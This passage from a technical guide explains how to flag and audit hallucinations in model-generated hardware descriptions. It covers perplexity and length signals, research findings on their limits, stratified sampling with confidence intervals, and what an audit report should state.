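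This evidence comes from plots, without a correlation coefficient, and a weak relationship is hard to see in a plot. The automatic checker also agreed only weakly to moderately with human graders on whether the source supported a claim, and labelling errors would make any relationship even harder to see. The result is therefore compatible with the AUROCs of around 0.65 found for short answers.

False claims also recurred when the model wrote about the same topic several times. With the ordinary version, 23% of the distinct unsupported claims on science topics appeared in at least two texts, compared with 24% of supported claims. On a separate set of AI topics, the model repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, as a tool for generating molecular structures. Seeing the same statement in a regenerated description is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

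### Consistency and correctness

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether detection scores reflect correctness or only consistency. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the options. On a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. The untuned Llama3-8B made the same error with the original prompt, so an ordinary benchmark would count the two mistakes as the same, but it changed its answer when the order of the options changed.

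For each model, the researchers compared the average perplexity of correct and incorrect answers, and then of consistent and inconsistent ones. The table shows the p-values over the 16 models. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

| Question set | Correct or incorrect | Consistent or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.899 | Below 0.001 |
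| Wiki-FACTOR (statements from Wikipedia) | 0.039 | Below 0.001 |
| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

Perplexity differed by correctness as well as consistency on two of the three sets, so Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that detectors measure consistency instead of correctness is a little too strong for perplexity. However, the p-values don't measure how well perplexity would rank individual answers. On TruthfulQA, where most errors stayed the same whatever the prompt, perplexity had no detectable relationship with correctness. On Med-HALT, most of the models changed their answers to at least half of the questions. So perplexity seems more likely to detect guesses than errors a model has learned.

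### When a familiar pattern gives the wrong answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has never seen that resembles a familiar pattern. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A parameter, ρ, set how often a person's surname determined an attribute. It never did at ρ = 0, and it did 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, with the attribute otherwise chosen at random. The researchers trained small models on some of the people and tested whether detectors could recognize hallucinations about the others.

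Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ increased for perplexity, two entropy scores, an attention score and a probe of the model's internal states. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people was also less effective at high ρ. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better than smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models answering real factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, most detectors were barely better than chance on the fifth of answers with the strongest associations. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 weren't in that test, but the models' stated confidence and the consistency of their answers also rose with the association.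 Co-occurrence is only a rough substitute for ρ, since things that often appear together may differ in other ways too.

Naming conventions create similar associations in hardware. Engineers usually end the name of an active-low signal, one that takes effect at 0, with `_n`. Suppose that 95% of signals with such names are active-low, and that a model without the source code always gives "low" a probability of 0.95. If it writes "low" for 1,000 of these signals, it will be right about 950 times and wrong about 50. The model's confidence is justified on average, but the word has an NLL of 0.05 in every case, so the NLL can't distinguish the wrong descriptions from the right ones.

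The paper also proves a version of this for a simplified problem, in which the label follows a pattern 99% of the time in some regions of the data and is random elsewhere. The theorem covers certain regression models that fit every training example and still generalize well. With enough data, their confidence on unseen cases in the patterned regions approaches 0.98, so any fixed threshold below 0.98 accepts the wrong predictions along with the right ones. The proof extends to some very wide neural networks, but it is at best an analogy for a language model writing prose.

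### What very predictable technical text consists of

A model's certainty would be more reassuring if it came from copying a reliable source. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) tested whether the text a model is most certain of comes from its training data. They had Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, write five continuations of each of 160 passages from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, and searched the training data for exact matches.

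| Exact matches in the training data | Drugs | Cryptography | Genetics | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 62% | 64% | 75% |
| 1–4 | 7.5% | 11% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| 5–49 | 9.3% | 13% | 11% | 9.3% |
| 50 or more | 50% | 14% | 17% | 8% |

Only 41% of the 4,701 runs appeared in the training data. The researchers found the unmatched runs coherent, so the model had mostly written new text that was highly predictable in context. One run in a passage about cryptography was "string of characters that is used to decrypt". About 21% of the runs repeated part of the prompt. Passages about drugs had the most matches, probably because the training data contains a lot of medical literature that repeats long drug names.

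The true share of copied text may be somewhat higher, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from Pythia and could miss some matches. The probabilities reflect a sampling temperature of 0.7, which pushes more tokens above 0.9. Lower temperatures produced many more runs of these tokens on genetics, but the share of runs with a match stayed at about a third.

Wuhrmann and colleagues didn't check whether the text was true, but their results suggest that low perplexity often reflects stock phrases, long names and repetition. A description with a lot of such text can have low perplexity even if its few specific values are wrong. Text that exactly matches a training document can also be false, because the document could be wrong or describe a different component.

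### Why a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate

Some hallucinations would occur even if all the training data were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove this for calibrated models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. They apply this idea to whole statements. If a calibrated model produces each statement in a group with the same probability, that probability matches the average frequency of those statements in real text.

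Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what someone had for lunch.

1. Suppose 20% of the facts in the training data appear there exactly once. This share is the monofact rate.
2. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the facts in new text of the same kind will be missing from the training data.
3. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen.
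4. Far more of the unseen statements are false than true, and the model has no way to tell them apart. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

In its simplest form, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

> hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a monofact rate of 20%, a miscalibration of 2%, a million possible falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, the hallucination rate is at least about 17%.

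The proof assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version with weaker assumptions gives no useful limit once the training data is large enough. The argument also doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, as the highest value of an 8-bit counter follows from arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact, which a model can learn only from data. A register address in a private chip is also arbitrary.

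Models don't have to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in the training data either. Descriptions written from a supplied source also don't have to contain hallucinations, because a reader can check them against that source and remove the errors. The bound is therefore most relevant when a model describes obscure components from memory.

Further training can reduce hallucinations but make a model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that a model that never errs can't be calibrated. But poor calibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In a small simulation by Ramesh and colleagues, giving extra weight to some true facts reduced hallucinations modestly and unevenly, while random noise increased them.

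The errors in this proof don't have to be confident. If a model spreads 20% of its probability over millions of false statements, each one is very unlikely, and perplexity may well flag it. The `_n` signals show that calibration also allows confident errors, since one in 20 of the values to which a calibrated model gives a 95% probability is wrong.

### When no cut-off helps

Suppose that true and false descriptions have the same distribution of scores. Any cut-off then flags the same share h of both groups. If the base rate is b, precision is

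> bh / (bh + (1 − b)h) = b

so the flagged descriptions contain no more errors than a random selection. The AUROC is 0.5. Entropy, the largest single NLL and any other score computed from the token probabilities have the same limit if those probabilities have the same distribution in true and false text. Adding length helps only if false descriptions differ in length, or in how length and probability go together.

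A batch probably contains both confident errors and guesses. Suppose 40% of the false descriptions have the same score distribution as the true ones, and the signal separates the other 60% from true descriptions with an AUROC of 0.80. The overall AUROC is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68. Even if a better score separated the guesses perfectly, the overall AUROC would rise only to 0.80.

Detecting the remaining errors requires information that the model didn't have or didn't use. In the serial-port example, the team could add the file with the parity constant to the prompt and score the finished description again. The model might then give "No" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.90. The description's perplexity would rise from 1.22 to 1.36, and the wrong word would have an NLL of 4.6.

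## Auditing a batch and reporting the result

Flags show an engineer where to start checking, but they don't measure how many descriptions in a batch are false. To estimate that number, the team has to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged descriptions. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Remove truncated and broken outputs, and record how many there were.
2. Group the remaining descriptions by prompt type, and by writing model if there is more than one.
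3. Flag descriptions within each group, separately for perplexity and for length. Fix the cut-offs, whether percentiles or robust limits, before anyone reads the descriptions.
4. Draw one random sample from the flagged descriptions and another from the unflagged ones.
5. Shuffle the two samples together and have experts judge each claim without seeing the scores or flags.
6. Estimate how many descriptions are false and what share of them the flags caught, with confidence intervals.
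7. Decide whether to release, correct or regenerate the batch.

Text searches can find many broken outputs. Among the TLA+ specifications that Bisharat and colleagues tested, at least 243 lacked the closing line that the language requires, and 12.6% of files contained stray semicolons from other programming languages. In prose, the equivalents are a missing full stop, leaked reasoning markers and nearly empty texts. The team should report how many outputs it removed, because the estimated error rate covers only the rest. If a model wrote 10,300 descriptions and 300 were broken, the error rate applies to the other 10,000.

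The experts need a written rule that states whether a claim must be true or must be supported by the source, and what to do when they can't tell. The usual rule is that one false claim makes the whole description false. The experts shouldn't see the flags, because an expert who knows that a description was flagged will probably look harder for errors, which would make the flags seem more precise than they are. It's also worth having two experts independently judge some of the same descriptions to see how often they disagree.

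### One batch, worked through

Suppose a team has flagged the 500 descriptions with the highest perplexity in a batch of 10,000, and its experts have time to check 500 in total.

| | Descriptions | Checked | False in the sample | Estimated false in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 150 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 300 | 27 (9%) | 855 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 87 | 1,005 |

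The batch contains about 1,005 false descriptions, of which 150, or 15%, were flagged. Dividing the 87 false descriptions in the sample by the sample size of 500 would give an error rate of 17.4%. That is far too high because flagged descriptions make up 40% of the sample but only 5% of the batch. The error rate of each group, flagged and unflagged, has to be weighted by that group's share of the batch.

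Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the statistical argument for this method in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They group answers by the model's stated confidence, sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only decide which group an answer belongs to. Likewise, if perplexity is a poor signal, the flags are less useful but the estimate is still unbiased.

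If a group has N descriptions and a share p of the n checked ones is false, the standard error of the estimated number of false descriptions is

> N × √( (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1) )

The factor 1 − n/N reduces the standard error when the experts have checked a large part of the group. Here the standard error is 12.6 for the flagged descriptions and 154.7 for the unflagged ones. Multiplying each standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of an approximate 95% confidence interval.

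| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged descriptions that are false (precision) | 30% | 25–35% |
| Share of unflagged descriptions that are false | 9% | 6–12% |
| False descriptions among the flagged | 150 | 125–175 |
| False descriptions among the unflagged | 855 | 552–1,158 |
| False descriptions in the batch | 1,005 | 701–1,309 |
| Share of false descriptions that the flags caught (recall) | 15% | 11–21% |

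The unflagged sample accounts for more than 99% of the variance of the total. Each false description found in it represents about 32 in the batch, compared with 2.5 for each one found in the flagged sample. If the experts checked the other 300 flagged descriptions, the uncertainty in the total would fall only from ±304 to ±303. Checking 300 more unflagged descriptions instead would reduce it to ±212.

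Recall needs a different calculation because it is a ratio whose estimates don't spread symmetrically. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in legal document searches, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search missed. In simulations of large legal collections, the ordinary normal interval contained the true recall 86% of the time instead of 95%. The method Webber recommends reached 95%. It starts from a weak assumption about the error rate in each group, updates it with the sample, draws many plausible totals for both groups and takes the middle 95% of the resulting recall values. In the example above, it also gives about 11% to 21%. Applying it to the total would move both ends of the interval up by roughly 40.

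Small samples of unflagged descriptions are especially misleading. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among 100,000 unretrieved ones, so recall is 25%. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the average estimate of recall is 31%. In about one audit in 20, the unretrieved sample would contain no relevant documents, and the estimated recall would be 100%. Webber points out that this bias gives people evaluating their own searches an incentive to check fewer documents.

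By this estimate, if the team corrected every false description among the 500 flagged ones, about 855 false ones would remain, and the error rate would fall only from 10% to 8.6%. A team that needs an error rate of no more than 5% would have to either change the prompt or the model and regenerate the batch, or check the remaining 9,500 descriptions, which would take almost 800 hours at five minutes each. The team would need to draw new samples from a regenerated batch, since the old ones don't measure its error rate.

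### Where to spend the checks

The best way to divide 500 checks depends on which number the team cares about most. These are the results for three divisions, assuming the same error rates as before:

| Flagged and unflagged checked | Precision | Total false | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 300 | 30% ± 5 | 1,005 ± 304 | 11–21% |
| 100 and 400 | 30% ± 8 | 1,005 ± 264 | 10–21% |
| 39 and 461 | 30% ± 14 | 1,005 ± 252 | 9–23% |

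The last row gives the smallest error for the total. It uses Neyman allocation, which makes each sample proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. But so few flagged descriptions are checked that the estimates of precision and recall become less certain. Webber found that using 20% of the checks on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest came close to the narrowest recall interval in a range of cases, though this would make precision hard to estimate. In this example, recall is about equally certain with either of the first two divisions, so checking 200 flagged descriptions is a reasonable choice.

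Groups can also be too small to justify an equal share of the checks. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by stated confidence. With 200 checks divided equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. The ideal allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, lowered it only slightly further, to 2.41.

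More elaborate designs seem to add little. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared several on datasets with complete human judgments. It recommends starting with proportional sampling within bands of similar scores and a weighted average of the judgments. In its main tests with ten bands, the best fixed correction based on the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Using a pilot sample to decide where to check next sometimes helped more. But on one dataset, where it improved the estimates for 17 of 19 systems, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

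A team could divide its unflagged descriptions into bands by perplexity in the same way, but the benefit is small if perplexity only weakly predicts errors. If five equal bands had error rates of 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%, sampling each band proportionally would lower the variance of the estimated error rate by only about 1% compared with a simple random sample. Checking more descriptions helps far more. If the experts checked about 1,100 unflagged descriptions instead of 300, they would halve the uncertainty in the unflagged error rate from ±3.2 to ±1.6 percentage points.

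### When the judges make mistakes

The intervals above assume that the experts are always right. Suppose instead that they miss 10% of false descriptions and wrongly reject 2% of true ones. The share they mark false is then

> marked false = 0.90 × b + 0.02 × (1 − b)

where b is the real error rate. Solving for b in each group gives 31.8% for the flagged descriptions and 8.0% for the unflagged ones. The estimated total falls from 1,005 to about 915, and recall rises from 15% to 17%. The 2% rate matters more than the 10% rate here because true descriptions are so much more common. Choi and colleagues derive this correction and warn that larger samples can't remove the uncertainty about the judges' own error rates. To estimate those rates, a team can have a panel settle a subset of the judgments more carefully.

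Replacing most of the experts with a language model introduces the same problem on a larger scale. People still have to check enough descriptions to measure how often the model accepts true text and how often it accepts false text. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions, with one model judging the other's answers. Using the judge would have required fewer human judgments than checking a random sample directly in only six pairs, and in none of the 56 on a set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human judgments as checking directly. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

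### A direct audit of generated captions

If errors are rare or the signals are weak, a team can skip the flags and check the generated text directly. *CaTS-Bench* did this for captions that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about time series, such as monthly border crossings. The paper reports that over 98.6% of about 2,900 captions were correct, but its detailed results cover 2,879 individual claims, of which about 41 were wrong. All claims about standard deviations were correct, as were 98% of those about averages and upward trends.

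With three claims per caption, an error rate of 1.4% per claim could mean errors in up to about 4% of captions. The audit included only claims found by searching for keywords such as "mean", "peak" and "increasing", so the result doesn't cover statements phrased in other ways.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests why the captions were so accurate. The prompt included the correct mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, along with details such as units and location. Without this information, only 5 of 50 captions were correct, compared with 49 of 50 with it. Using a program to extract reset values and port names from the source file and add them to the prompt might therefore prevent more errors than flagging could catch. Time series captions are an easier case, though, because a program can calculate most of the facts they contain.

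### Combining perplexity and length

A team with two signals can flag a description if either exceeds its cut-off, only if both do, or if a weighted combination is high. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 descriptions are false, and perplexity and length have AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.62. Suppose also that the two scores are normally distributed and independent, both among the true descriptions and among the false ones. Each signal flags the 500 descriptions with its highest scores.

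| Rule | Flagged | False among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 500 | 150 | 30% | 15% |
| Length | 500 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| Both | 31 | 15 | 49% | 1.5% |
| Either | 969 | 235 | 24% | 24% |
| Perplexity with a lower cut-off | 969 | 250 | 26% | 25% |
| Best weighted combination | 969 | 279 | 29% | 28% |

Requiring both signals gives a short list of descriptions, about half of them false, which is useful if the experts have only a few hours. Flagging on either signal catches more errors than perplexity alone did with 500 flags, but mainly because it flags nearly twice as many descriptions. Lowering the perplexity cut-off to flag as many would catch slightly more errors than the "either" rule. Unlike a weighted combination, that rule treats the weaker signal as equal to the stronger one.

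How much a combination gains depends on the correlation between the signals. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances between the average scores of false and true descriptions, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation within each group, the best weighted combination separates them by

> √( (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²) )

The table uses the same two signals and includes the correlations of −0.42 and 0.84 that *The Illusion of Progress* found for Mistral and Llama.

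| Correlation | AUROC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.84 | 0.72 |

When perplexity and length are negatively correlated, each tends to catch descriptions that the other misses. At a correlation of 0.58, adding length detects no more than perplexity alone. Above that, the best combination subtracts length, so it measures whether perplexity is high for a description of that length. Those two correlations come from true and false answers pooled together, so the rows that use them are only illustrations.

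*Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports that AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors rose from −0.2 to 0.4. The pattern appears reversed because the comparison held constant each predictor's effect after adjusting for the other, so a higher correlation also made each predictor stronger by itself. The formula above is appropriate for a team that has measured the two AUROCs separately.

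*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) describes a classifier that used both perplexity and token length to screen for unusual prompts. It raised fewer false alarms than perplexity alone.

Recent evidence on fitted scores for hallucination is mixed. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, fitted a logistic regression to perplexity, two other token-probability scores and a measure of how far an answer's meaning was from the supplied passages. They tested it on short answers, some with a deliberate factual change, and matched true and false answers by length so that length couldn't be used to tell them apart. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the fitted score had a higher AUROC than perplexity in three, a lower one in four and the same in one. Its estimated probabilities were more accurate,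 with an average calibration error of 0.035 compared with 0.072. On human-annotated answers from RAGTruth, its AUROC was somewhat higher than perplexity's, at 0.643 compared with 0.584.

The audit above supplies 500 checked examples for fitting a classifier, 87 of them false. The team should give each unflagged example about 13 times the weight of a flagged one, to match the mix in the batch, and test the classifier on descriptions left out of the fitting. With so few false examples, the classifier can probably support at most two features.

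Length can also mislead a classifier if the examples come from different sources. *ToolHACE* (2026), which presents a dataset of model responses that use software tools, reports that the length of the final answer alone could identify two of its hallucination classes. The problem was fixed by adding copies that kept the same answer but changed the context to make it correct. If a team's false examples came mostly from a wordy prompt template, its classifier might learn to recognize the template. Villani and colleagues tested length by itself because many uncertainty scores correlate with it.

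### Follow-up checks

A team can run less demanding checks on flagged descriptions before an expert reads them. These checks differ in how much work they take and in what they can establish.

| Check | Rough cost | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate again and compare | About ten more generations per description | The model is unsure | A repeated statement is true |
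| Look up names | A fraction of a second per name | A signal, package or reference exists | It does what the description states |
| Compare claims with documents | A model call per claim, or minutes of an expert's time | A document supports or contradicts the claim | The document is right and up to date |
| Run code or tests | Time to write a test, then usually seconds | What the component does in the tested cases | What it does in other cases, or why |

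Generating the text again is the only one of these checks that needs no outside source, but it is also the weakest. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled ten answers to most of their questions and grouped them by meaning. In 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset, all the answers had the same meaning. The share was highest for fictional financial texts with similar names and nearby figures, which resemble a source file full of similar signal names. Token probabilities helped in some of these cases, but 21% to 56% of them had lower uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

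Pawar and colleagues' classifier combining both kinds of evidence had the best or joint-best AUROC in 11 of 26 comparisons, but no method was best in all of them. The classifier also needs labelled examples from the same kind of task.

Looking up names is quick enough to do for the whole batch, flagged or not. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) extracted every package that model-written Python code imported and searched for it in the official package index. They checked the titles of scientific references in a similar way. Invented package names often appeared in the training data, so a model could well write them with high probability and repeat them when asked again. A lookup would still show that they were invented, unless someone has published a package under the same name.

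Comparing claims with documents takes more judgment. For tasks such as summarization, Ravichander and colleagues had a language model split each text into separate facts and decide whether the source supported each one. People agreed with 91% of these decisions for summaries and 92% for simplified texts, in samples of 100 each. That is good enough to sort descriptions for an expert. But a 9% error rate matches the rate among the unflagged descriptions in the worked example, so treating the decisions as final could produce as many mistakes as it finds.

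Running the component gives the strongest evidence of how it behaves. A simulation can show in seconds that a counter resets to 1, even if the description, the comment and ten regenerated descriptions all give 0. A test can disprove a claim that something never happens, such as that a module never drops a packet, but it can't prove the claim. Proving it requires a formal proof, like the equivalence checks available for circuits.

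### What to report

An audit report must state which model scored the text, what the prompt contained, how the team set the cut-off, how many flagged and unflagged descriptions it checked, who judged them and by what rule, and the error rate in each group. Without the error rate for unflagged descriptions, a reader can't work out recall or the number of errors left in the batch.

The report should name the scoring model and prompt because changing them can produce very different results for the same text. Ansari and Agrahari scored the same 875 answers from RAGTruth with four models, and perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.515 to 0.615. The supplied context had a larger effect. When one model answered from only the best-matching passage, 71 of its 100 answers were unsupported and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.285, so the unsupported answers tended to be more probable under the model than the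 supported ones. With two passages, the AUROC was 0.754.

A complete report can be short. This one describes the worked example, with invented details added:

> We generated 10,300 descriptions and removed 300 that were truncated or broken. We scored the rest with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the original prompt and source file in its context, and flagged the 5% with the highest mean NLL within each of four prompt types. Two hardware engineers checked random samples of flagged and unflagged descriptions against the source files, without knowing which were flagged. They counted a description as false if it contained at least one unsupported claim, and agreed on 46 of the 50 descriptions that both judged. Of the 200 descriptions sampled from the 500 flagged, 30% were false (95% interval 25–35%). Of the 300 sampled from the 9,500 unflagged, 9% were false (6–12%). We estimate that the batch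 contains 1,005 false descriptions (701–1,309) and that we flagged 15% of them (11–21%).
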